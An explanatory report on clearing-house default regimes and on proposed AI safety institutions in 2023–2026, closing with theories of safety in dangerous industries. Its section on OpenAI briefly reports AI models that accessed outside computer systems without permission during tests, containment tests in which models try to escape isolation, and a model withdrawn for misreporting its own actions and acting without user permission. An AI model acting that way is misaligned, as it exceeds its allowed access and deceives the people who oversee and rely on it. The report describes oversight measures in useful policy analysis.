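In April 2012, committees of central banks and securities regulators published the *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures* (PFMI), a set of standards for national regulators to put into law. Three of its requirements matter most here.

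A clearing house must set initial margin high enough to cover at least 99% of the likely price movements between a member's last payment and the sale of its positions. The movement may still exceed the margin on two or three days a year, but the clearing house loses money only if the member also fails.

It must also have enough other resources to survive the default of its largest member, including that member's affiliates, in "extreme but plausible" markets. Clearing houses that handle complex products, or that are important in several countries, must be able to survive the default of their two largest members. The industry calls these standards Cover 1 and Cover 2. A clearing house must also have rules for sharing out any loss that its resources do not cover.

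Suppose a clearing house tests its members against a severe price shock. Bank A would lose $800 million more than its margin, and Bank B $600 million more. A Cover 1 fund would need $800 million and a Cover 2 fund $1,400 million. Members contribute in proportion to their own test losses, so A supplies 20% of the fund and B supplies 15%. The shock then happens and both banks fail.

| Millions of dollars | Cover 1 fund | Cover 2 fund |
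|---|---|---|
| Size of default fund | 800 | 1,400 |
| Loss beyond A's and B's margin | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Paid from A's and B's own contributions | 280 | 490 |
| Paid by the clearing house | 50 | 50 |
| Paid from surviving members' contributions | 520 | 860 |
| Loss still uncovered | 550 | 0 |

The larger fund covers both failures with $50 million left over. With the smaller one, the clearing house has to ask the surviving members for more money. If its rules let it collect an amount equal to what they had already contributed, it raises another $520 million but is still $30 million short.

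The clearing house could then pay less to the traders whose contracts had gained value. If it owed them $600 million that day, it would pay $570 million, or 95 cents on the dollar. As a last step, it could cancel contracts. The main argument for collecting more in advance is that the surviving firms have to find the extra $520 million during the crisis that has just ruined two of their competitors.

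The protection that even a Cover 2 fund gives depends on the price shock chosen for the test. Suppose A's margin was $2,000 million and its total loss in the test was $2,800 million, which is $800 million more than its margin. If prices move a quarter further than the test assumed, A loses $3,500 million, and the loss beyond its margin almost doubles to $1,500 million. That is more than both banks together lost beyond their margins in the test, so A's failure alone would exhaust a fund built to survive two failures.

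### Standards, mandates and rescue rules

A clearing house that has used up its resources needs either a recovery plan or a public authority with the power to take control of it. These arrangements lagged well behind the growth in clearing.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2009 | G20 leaders commit to compulsory clearing |
| April 2012 | Regulators publish the PFMI |
| November 2012 | First clearing requirements take effect in Japan |
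| March 2013 | First requirements for swaps take effect in the United States |
| October 2014 | International guidance on recovery plans |
| June 2016 | First requirements take effect in the European Union |
| July 2017 | Detailed international guidance on taking control of a failing clearing house |
| August 2022 | Most of the EU's law on failing clearing houses takes effect |

The standards came seven months before the first mandate and four years before the European one. This was a better sequence than in American nuclear power, where utilities ordered large reactors before regulators set the rules on emergency cooling. The EU's rescue law, however, came six years after its mandate. Britain had given the Bank of England powers over failing clearing houses in 2014, but in much of the EU, authorities facing such a failure before 2022 would have had to improvise or rely on ordinary insolvency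 law.

### A Norwegian trader's default

Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm was operating under the new European rules when one trader's losses used up most of its commodities default fund. Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded electricity contracts with his own money, had bet that the gap between Nordic and German power prices would narrow. On 10 September 2018 the gap widened by about 17 times its normal daily change. Aas could not meet the margin call, and Nasdaq declared him in default the next day.

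Nasdaq auctioned Aas's positions to a small group of bidders on 12 September. The loss exceeded his deposits by €114 million. Nasdaq paid €7 million of this, and the other members paid €107 million, nearly two thirds of their fund, which they had to refill within days.

Losses were absorbed in the order the rules set, and Nasdaq's clearing house stayed open, unlike those in Paris, Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong, which had no default fund. But the margin was much too small for a position of that size in such a thin market. LCH.Clearnet had hedged Lehman's swaps for nine days before its first auction and could compel its members to take part. Nasdaq had fewer ways to hedge and sold the position within two days. Sweden's financial regulator later fined it 300 million kronor for failings in its risk management.

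The split of the losses also raised a question about incentives, because the company that had set the margin and accepted Aas as a member paid €7 million, while the members paid about 15 times as much.

### The margin calls of March 2020

When the coronavirus pandemic hit markets in March 2020, clearing houses faced few defaults and had no shortage of resources, but the firms that had to pay them margin came under strain. Daily variation margin calls peaked at about $140 billion on 9 March, and total initial margin rose by roughly $300 billion over the month.

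Winning traders might not lend out the variation margin they receive, and initial margin stays at the clearing house. Because most clearing houses calculate initial margin from recent price movements, they ask for more just as cash becomes scarce. A fund with $100 million of initial margin might have to find another $50 million without having lost money or made a new trade. Some funds sold assets to raise the money, which pushed prices down further.

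Clearing members absorbed some losses that could otherwise have reached a clearing house. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO lost about $200 million when one American client could not pay. Ronin Capital, a small trading firm, failed to meet the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's capital requirements, and the exchange auctioned its positions.

This was a good result, but the Federal Reserve helped by buying about $1 trillion of US government bonds within weeks and lending freely to dealers. Nobody knows how many members would have missed their payments without that help, or how the American clearing houses would have managed without help in October 1987.

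### Nickel trades that never happened

In March 2022 the London Metal Exchange, whose own clearing house guaranteed its trades, avoided a test of its default fund by cancelling nickel trades. Nickel had closed at about $48,000 a tonne on Monday 7 March, far above the previous week's price after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and it passed $100,000 early the next morning. A Chinese producer, Tsingshan, had bet heavily on a falling price, mostly through private contracts with banks. The exchange could not see these contracts.

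At 8:15 the exchange suspended nickel trading, and it later cancelled all of that day's trades, worth about $12 billion. At that morning's prices, its clearing house would have had to call almost $20 billion of margin, and the exchange feared several members would default. Trading stayed suspended for more than a week.

Some traders still bore the cost. Anyone who had sold nickel that morning at $80,000 a tonne, $32,000 above Monday's closing price, lost that contract. The hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street sued, and English courts ruled for the exchange in 2023 and 2024. In Paris in 1974, the authorities had also tried to spare the losing side by changing the settlement price, but the courts there overturned the decision.

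No member defaulted, so the episode was not a failure of the default fund. It is still evidence against the regime, because the published order of losses was never used. The exchange judged that the outcome would be unacceptable and made other parties bear the losses. Members who expect the exchange to intervene in this way have less reason to worry about the size of one another's positions. In 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the exchange £9.2 million over its controls that morning.

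### Eggs in one basket

Critics of compulsory clearing object that it concentrates risk in a few companies no government could allow to fail. A bank's failure hurts the firms that traded with it, but a large clearing house trades with every major bank, so if it stopped paying, they would all lose their hedges at once. Its owners and members may also take more risk if they expect a public rescue.

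Opening more clearing houses does not remove the problem. Sourbes notes in *CCPs confront the difficult maths of default management* that LCH.Clearnet was the only clearing house for interest rate swaps when Lehman failed, and that there are now more, with the same members. If a large bank failed today, the surviving members might have to lend traders to several clearing houses, bid in several auctions and refill several default funds in the same week.

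Supporters reply that the risk existed before clearing and was harder to see. AIG's trading partners did not know how much protection it had sold to others. A clearing house has a record of every position it guarantees, collects margin daily and can offset a bank's losses with some firms against its gains with others. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, made the point in a 2011 speech, citing Mark Twain's advice to put all your eggs in one basket and watch that basket.

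The record since 2008 supports this reply for cases in which one large firm fails in a market with many healthy bidders, as Lehman did. It gives much less support for cases in which several large members fail together, since central banks stepped in before that could happen. The nickel market also showed a limit of Bernanke's argument, because a clearing house cannot monitor positions that traders hold elsewhere.

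### US Treasury securities

The largest new mandate covers the roughly $30 trillion market in US government debt (Treasuries). A buyer or seller can fail before a trade settles, even though the government itself is very unlikely to miss a payment. Treasuries also serve as collateral for short-term loans called repos, in which one firm sells securities and agrees to buy them back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price.

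In December 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required clearing houses for Treasuries to make their members clear most repos and certain cash trades (ordinary purchases and sales). One aim was to end hybrid clearing, which National Law Review's *To IDB or to ECN?* explains. A broker's platform often stands between a buyer and a seller. If only the seller belongs to the clearing house, the clearing house guarantees the seller's half of the trade but cannot see whether the buyer is likely to pay.

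The original deadlines were the end of 2025 for cash trades and June 2026 for repos. In February 2025 the SEC postponed both by a year, to 31 December 2026 and 30 June 2027.

For years the Fixed Income Clearing Corporation (FICC) was the only clearing house in this market. It belongs to the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which also runs the stock depository founded in 1973. The SEC (2025) approved CME Securities Clearing as a competitor in December 2025. ICE Clear Credit followed in early 2026 and began clearing cash trades, with repos planned for later in the year, according to Bloomberg's *NYSE Owner Gets SEC Approval for Treasury Clearinghouse* (2026). Competition gives traders an alternative if FICC has trouble. It can also reduce netting, since a firm that buys through one clearing house and sells through another may have to post margin at both.

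The repo rule covered even a trade between two foreign firms if either belonged to an American clearing house. On 30 October 2026 the SEC (2026) exempted some repos with non-US counterparties, subject to limits and conditions, along with many repos between a clearing member and its own affiliates. The affiliate exemption weakens the rule relatively little, because those trades mostly move cash and securities within one group. The foreign exemption leaves some risk from outside firms uncleared, and how much will depend on the limits.

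Much of the Treasury market moved to central clearing before the law required it. In June 2026 DTCC surveyed FICC's full members, and 92% replied. DTCC's *Industry Readiness for U.S. Treasury Cash Clearing* reports that FICC was already clearing more than $1.2 trillion of cash trades a day, and that members estimated another $300 billion to $400 billion was not centrally cleared. The uncleared trades were roughly a fifth to a quarter of the combined total, though some of them may fall outside the rule. The survey does not estimate uncleared repos. Including repos, FICC's average daily volume exceeded $12 trillion, up 165% since the SEC first proposed the mandate in September 2022.

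FICC's protection against defaults has not changed as quickly. It has no separate default fund, and each member's margin also goes into a shared pool, which FICC sizes to cover the failure of its largest member and that member's affiliates. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2026) describes FICC's plan for a separate, all-cash fund that would cover the failure of the two largest. Surviving members would no longer risk losing their margin to pay for another member's failure.

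The plan would also cap what each surviving member could owe for defaults within a five-day period at twice its required contribution. Under the present rules, FICC can charge members round after round unless they give notice to leave, and it worries that a crisis could start a "rush for the exit". The cap would make members' losses more predictable but limit the money FICC could collect in a catastrophe.

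Smaller brokers complained that they would be paying for the clearing house's largest members, according to *Treasury Clearinghouse's Stress Fund Delayed By SEC Review* (Corso, 2026). In the worked example, Banks A and B alone determined the size of the Cover 2 fund but supplied only 35% of it, leaving the other members to supply the rest. FICC's plan would partly address this by charging extra margin to members whose losses in its daily tests grew too large, and by basing each member's contribution on its own test losses, with an initial minimum of $1 million.

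Two derivatives industry associations, FIA and ISDA, supported the fund and urged the SEC to approve it in time for FICC to introduce it before the mandate took effect. According to the FIA (2026), they objected to making members share losses not caused by a default, and wanted FICC to hold its own capital for those. They also wanted FICC to keep its ten-business-day period for grouping defaults, instead of shortening it to five, and to extend the period after each further default. DTCC had aimed to have the fund running by the end of 2026. On 10 September the SEC extended its review, less than four months before the cash deadline.

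## AI safety institutions modelled on these industries, 2023–2026

Clearing houses had common international standards before most governments made traders clear trades through them. AI reached more than a billion users without equivalent standards, and in 2025 and 2026 several people proposed AI institutions modelled on those in aviation, nuclear power or finance. By early December 2026 almost none of the proposed institutions had opened. Most of the protections in force were ones AI companies had imposed on themselves and could withdraw.

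### Users, spending and capability

The number of users measures dependence, while spending shows how much growth companies expect. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) reports 2026 capital spending plans for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta that total as much as $740 billion. The four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

Capability is the closest AI equivalent to the size of a reactor or an airliner. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could barely write a coherent line of code four years earlier. Anthropic's model Claude now writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's own systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that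 the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR's researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI itself, a source of growth that reactors did not have.

### The promises of 2023

Some protections came early. In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments, including to test their models for dangerous abilities. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described a form of staged approval, in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance and is ready to pause if it reaches one without the matching safeguards.

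Competition soon put pressure on the testing. Evaluators had six months to test OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week to test new models by April 2025, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first and had automated some of the tests. Automation may account for part of the reduction, but outsiders could not check this, and OpenAI was free to set its own timetable.

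California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act are binding, but neither requires a company to obtain a licence before releasing a model. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time. OpenAI has published a framework explaining how it complies with the California act and with the code of practice under the EU act.

### An ICAO for AI

On 17 September 2026 Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, wrote that AI may eventually need a safety regime similar to civil aviation's. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Alan Tan, who teaches aviation law in Singapore, suggests that the United States and China develop safeguards first, and that a UN-sponsored treaty and agency like ICAO bring in other countries later.

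The newsletter Regroup Playbook proposes copying ICAO's division of labour for AI, in which an international body writes common standards and national regulators enforce them. It would leave export controls and access to computing power to separate deals, so that commercial disputes stay out of the treaty, as governments kept them out in 1944.

ICAO cannot punish anyone, but a country can turn away an aircraft without a valid certificate. The AI equivalent would be for countries to bar uncertified models from their markets. That could work against a company selling a service, but much less well against a model whose files anyone can download.

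Governments are still far from a treaty. President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because China might overtake the United States, and China has accused those making them of "fearmongering". At the UN in September, Germany and Singapore proposed mandatory testing and incident reporting, and more than 30 countries backed a declaration in favour of exploring whether a new AI institution is needed.

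### Inspection by rivals

In September 2026, David Victor, a policy professor at the University of California San Diego, proposed a consortium modelled on INPO in the Los Angeles Times. Competing AI companies would send experts to inspect one another, as nuclear utilities have done since Three Mile Island. Victor sits on INPO's independent advisory board.

INPO borrows many of its inspectors from utilities. Victor expects AI companies to be reluctant to lend key employees or expose their trade secrets, and suggests that the consortium hire engineers who care about safety and pay them well. It should start with a few large companies operating in the United States.

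Enforcement is the weak point, as Victor recognises. Industries regulate themselves partly because they fear that the government will otherwise regulate them, and Victor thinks the US government can no longer make that threat credibly. Nuclear utilities faced a regulator that could shut their plants, and it shut Peach Bottom when peer pressure failed. Victor also doubts that any AI incident so far has been frightening enough to make companies accept serious inspection.

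### Self-regulation without a supervisor

The proposal that has advanced furthest comes from Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he called for an American standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, not clearing houses. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe FINRA in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* as an industry-funded organisation supervised by the SEC.

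The new body would set benchmarks that define a frontier model and update its tests perhaps every quarter. At first, companies would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. Models below the frontier, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

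Hassabis hoped to have the watchdog running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan to proceed without government oversight and to launch in late 2026 or early 2027. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

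According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same reporting, the White House had drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly objected. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. SAFA would accredit auditors, support testing and spell out what the companies' voluntary promises require. Its founders had not decided whether it should test models itself, and did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or most developers of open models.

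Zuckerberg argues that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Under that arrangement, the public's safety would depend on the least careful company.

FINRA's authority comes from law, which generally requires American brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. SAFA as planned would copy FINRA's funding and technical work but not its legal power, so a company that disliked a test result could leave SAFA.

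### Making insurers care

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines whether insurers could do some of a regulator's work. An insurer can charge a riskier company more, monitor its behaviour and refuse cover if it ignores safety standards. But insurance also gives a company less reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for accidents. Trout asks when the insurer's influence on safety outweighs this weaker incentive.

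The potential is greatest where a company could cause far more damage than it could pay for. Suppose an AI company has $50 billion of assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The average yearly harm is $500 million, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its average yearly loss is $50 million. A precaution that halves the risk would prevent $250 million of harm a year but save the company only $25 million. If the precaution costs $200 million a year, the company has no financial reason to pay for it.

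An insurer covering the full $500 billion would save $250 million a year from the same precaution, and could offer the company a large enough discount to make the precaution worthwhile. If the policy covered only $100 billion, the insurer and the company together would save at most $75 million, and the precaution would again be too expensive. Insurance therefore encourages the precaution only if it covers enough of the loss, and private insurers may not offer that much cover, as reactor owners found in the 1950s.

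Trout recommends legally requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised mutual that covers a few major developers, much as NEIL insures nuclear utilities. Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. The law would provide the enforcement, because a developer that no one would insure could not operate. Critics point out that insurers elsewhere have underpriced their cover to win customers, or have encouraged box-ticking. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund the research.

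### Audits that expire

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) borrows mainly from financial auditing. It proposes that independent auditors see confidential information about a company's models, security and management, then publish conclusions that outsiders could use.

They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second, which they recommend the leading developers adopt soon, gives auditors more access to confidential information and relies less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth level. Findings would lapse when their assumptions no longer held, as an airworthiness certificate does when an aircraft no longer matches its approved design.

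A body like the one that supervises American company auditors could revoke an AI auditor's accreditation. The pressure on developers would be less direct. Governments could refuse to buy unaudited systems, and insurers could ask for an audit before offering cover. Auditors would also need some protection from the companies that pay them. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposals include a system for assigning evaluators so that developers cannot choose a lenient one.

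### A voluntary order and a forced withdrawal

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a "de facto" licensing system.

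Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that officials had resisted anything like "an FDA for AI" but began improvising because they feared cyberattacks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the order to go further and make testing compulsory.

The government showed in June that it could remove a model from the market, which is more power than any of the proposed private bodies would have. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. A company cannot design a model to meet a standard it has not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it consistently. In nuclear power, by contrast, a reactor applicant knows which rules it has to meet, and the safeguards committee has had to publish its advice since 1957.

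### OpenAI's reviews and halt system

During 2026, models from several companies accessed outside computer systems without permission during tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the controls the company tightened after one such incident in July. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from isolated research systems to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of their isolation, which it calls containment, a word borrowed from nuclear reactors.

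OpenAI has also adopted safety cases. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job that runs a model as an autonomous agent must be linked to an approved safety case. The job receives an identity number, and each time it needs output from a model, the software checks with a central service, Control Room, that the job still has permission. The output ends within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room fails, every job loses permission.

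Like the FAA's nationwide ground stop, this lets staff halt activity before they understand the problem. It cannot undo what the model has already done outside OpenAI's systems.

The reviews have affected both training and releases. In August OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In the autumn it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to act without the user's permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator thezvi, praised the decision but noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described it as normal business because users would not have liked the model. A harder test of the reviews will be a dangerous model that customers want. OpenAI both writes and approves the safety cases, with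 oversight from a committee of its foundation's board.

### Anthropic's evaluators and waiting periods

In September 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Altman promised that OpenAI would also use embedded evaluators, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace*.

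The nearest nuclear equivalent to Anthropic's evaluators is the NRC's resident inspectors, but the inspectors work for a regulator, while Anthropic invites its evaluators in. Victor thinks the evaluators lack the necessary independence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that by December the companies were also giving evaluators less than full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. Even limited access can produce useful information, such as METR's estimate of Anthropic's faster progress, which METR could not have made from public data.

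In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* confirmed that evaluators had started work and called for five kinds of legal requirement, including testing, audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions). The company said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it would wait longer if not satisfied by January.

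Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is so small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors have not stopped. The delay's stated purpose was to give Anthropic's engineers time to work on security, and the estimate does not measure what they may achieve.

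Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, in an investor document. A false statement there would have carried legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that something was postponed.

Anthropic now also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei compares the wait to a reactor's control rod and wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Airlines seeking permission for longer twin-engine flights had to operate for a year at the previous approved level, with a published limit on engine failures. Anthropic has set a waiting period but no comparable reliability standard that the model must meet by the end of it.

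### Reporting AI incidents

Aviation's confidential reports go to NASA, which cannot punish the people who send them. AI has no similar system. California's law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and Anthropic has proposed the same deadline for reporting serious security incidents to a federal agency. SAFA's founders intend to write reporting rules for its members. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

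Companies publish some information voluntarily. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, 25 organisations in nine countries have filed reports under the Hiroshima code, a set of voluntary principles begun by the G7 governments. These reports mostly describe a company's safety practices, so they resemble annual statements more than pilots' reports of near misses.

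Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation recommends aviation's approach to investigation, which aims to prevent a repeat instead of assigning blame. Regroup Playbook would still punish gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. Reports would be harder to anonymise than in aviation, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a few companies that train frontier models. Someone must also be obliged to act on the reports, as no one was before the 2025 collision near Washington.

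### Before growth, during it or after an accident

| Measure | Date | What prompted it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing commitments | 2023 | Expected risks | Before most growth |
| California and EU laws | In force from 2025–2026 | Expected risks | During growth |
| US early access and forced withdrawal | June 2026 | Fear of cyberattacks | During growth |
| OpenAI's tighter reviews and halt system | Second half of 2026 | An incident in July | After an accident |
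| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | September 2026 | Faster progress and the July incident | During growth and after an accident |
| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait | November 2026 | General concern about the pace | During growth |

The July incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so "after an accident" here means after something much milder than Chernobyl. OpenAI and Anthropic responded to a precursor to a serious accident, which is better than American aviation did for most of its first fifty years.

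The other labels depend on how one measures growth. Judged by how much people depend on it, AI is already large, with more than a billion users, and the safety measures introduced since 2025 came late. If capability keeps rising at the present rate, those measures may prove to have come before most of its growth, as the FAA did in 1958.

### The case for waiting

There is a good argument that binding rules would be premature because too little is known about future AI models. Amodei now wants legislation, but thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. A detailed law written then would probably have regulated the wrong things. According to an article in Lawfare, many current bills still treat AI as a fixed technology, with definitions that may not fit the next generation of models. Anthropic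 proposes starting with thresholds based on computing power, but expects to replace them.

Rules can also protect the companies that helped to write them. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, responded to Amodei's November essay by arguing that such rules would let companies with plenty of lawyers shut out newcomers. Le Pogam also argued that Amodei had ignored who would control the regulators. A wait of 60 to 90 days that applied only to American companies could also use up a substantial part of the American lead over Chinese models, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months at most.

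These are strong reasons not to write today's technical thresholds into a law that is hard to amend. But waiting also causes problems, as it did for American utilities when regulators settled important reactor safety questions only after construction had begun.

The argument against early regulation is much weaker when applied to a duty to report incidents or admit independent inspectors. Lawmakers can impose either duty without predicting what the next model will do, and both would produce the evidence that opponents say is missing. Voluntary arrangements have already been tried, and under them OpenAI's testing time fell from months to days.

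## Conditions behind the successes, and whether new technologies meet them

AI companies and governments can copy aviation's reporting system or the nuclear industry's inspections, but the copies may fail if the originals relied on something particular to aircraft or reactors. Since Three Mile Island, social scientists have argued about why some dangerous systems fail so rarely. Their explanations conflict, but each implies conditions we can check a new technology against. Driverless cars meet more of these conditions than AI, which meets few of them fully.

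### When small failures combine

In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow summarises the theory he developed after Three Mile Island. The theory concerns two properties of a system. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not expect. Coupling is tight when there is no slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in.

A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so its operators may face a combination of faults that they do not understand and have no time to work out. A dam is also tightly coupled, but it is simple enough that everyone understands what happened if it breaks. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can take over a class.

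Perrow calls the resulting accidents "normal" because such systems cannot avoid them entirely, even if they are rare. He counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the staff could easily have handled any one alone. Collins, in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, retells an aviation case in which trouble with a coffee maker led to an airliner landing without flaps, reverse thrust or antiskid brakes and running off the end of the runway. Perrow concluded that society should redesign, shrink or give up the most dangerous of these systems.

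Perrow's theory explains fewer disasters than its fame suggests. He classes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as avoidable mistakes. He puts aircraft in the same part of his chart as nuclear plants, yet airlines became very safe. He accepts that most industries find ways to loosen their systems over time, as air traffic controllers did with fixed routes and minimum distances between aircraft.

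Perrow is more persuasive on why a clean record can mislead. A leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 4,000 people in 1984. The US government later counted 17 American chemical releases over 20 years that could have been as deadly if the wind, the time of day or the distance from housing had been different.

### Organisations that seldom fail

In the mid-1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, started from the opposite observation, that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began the work and that Karl Weick soon joined them. They studied air traffic control, an electricity company and the Navy's aircraft carriers.

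Perrow had argued that tightly coupled systems need central control because there is no time for debate, while complex systems need local control because only people close to the problem can understand it. He doubted that an organisation could have both. La Porte and Paula Consolini answered in 1991 that aircraft carriers switch between the two. In quiet periods, officers give orders and crews follow procedures. When aircraft are landing every minute, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, and a junior sailor can stop a landing. These organisations also train constantly and reward people who report their own mistakes.

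The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the American nuclear arsenal. The arsenal was a good test of the Berkeley group's optimism because no American weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan found a series of close calls in formerly classified archives. *Limits of safety*, a conference abstract on this research, gives three reasons why safety efforts fell short: extra safety devices created hidden ways for several parts to fail together, tight coupling let trouble spread quickly, and people protecting their own part of the organisation learned little from near-accidents.

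A backup can add danger. In January 1968, for example, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland. The bomber was there to watch an early-warning radar station, so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack on the station from a broken telephone line. If it had crashed into the station, commanders would have lost the radar and the observer together, which would have looked roughly like an attack.

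Sagan's results partly support both sides, although Perrow reports that Sagan found the high-reliability theory inadequate. The close calls support Perrow, but the absence of an accidental nuclear explosion is what the Berkeley group would expect from a careful organisation. Neither side had said in advance how many accidents would prove its theory wrong. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the dispute, leaves open whether any set of practices consistently prevents such accidents.

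*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* proposes an engineering approach meant to avoid the limits of both theories. Engineers who take this approach distinguish reliability from safety, because a part can work exactly as specified and still cause a crash, as the flight control software on the 737 MAX did twice.

### Learning by making mistakes

Four days after the Three Mile Island accident began, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended taking risks with new technology in *Trial Without Error* (1979). He opposed the demand that nobody try anything without a guarantee against error. He argued that first models are rarely reliable and that engineers improve them by finding out what goes wrong, so if society forbids the early trials, later generations have nothing to learn from.

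Wildavsky distinguished anticipation (preventing harm) from resilience (recovering from harm and learning from it). According to Wildavsky and Wildavsky's *Risk and Safety*, anticipation works only if people know what will go wrong, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires much less foresight, but a society needs spare money, knowledge and organisation to cope with whatever happens.

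Resilience also requires variety, which people who quote Wildavsky against regulation can easily miss. He wanted several energy sources so that if one failed, the others would keep working, and wrote that if nuclear power were about to dominate the industry, "I would want to limit it." In *Searching for Safety*, he also agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He and Perrow therefore disagreed less about principle than about facts, chiefly how much damage one failure could do. Trial and error is a good method unless the first serious error would leave no chance to try again.

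### How airliners became so reliable

In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, John Downer explains why extreme reliability is a different problem from ordinary reliability. To build something that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers must understand whatever might go wrong in 10,000 hours. For one failure in 100,000 hours, they must also understand events ten times rarer. Each further step adds stranger combinations of weather, wear and software inputs, until no test or model can cover them all.

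Airliner manufacturers improved safety by studying failures in service. Downer, in *Book Review*, calculates that at the accident rate of 1929, today's airlines would have more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. The improvement took decades and depended on keeping designs similar. Manufacturers delayed or gave up new materials and layouts that promised a commercial advantage, because lessons from an old aircraft apply to a new one only if they are similar.

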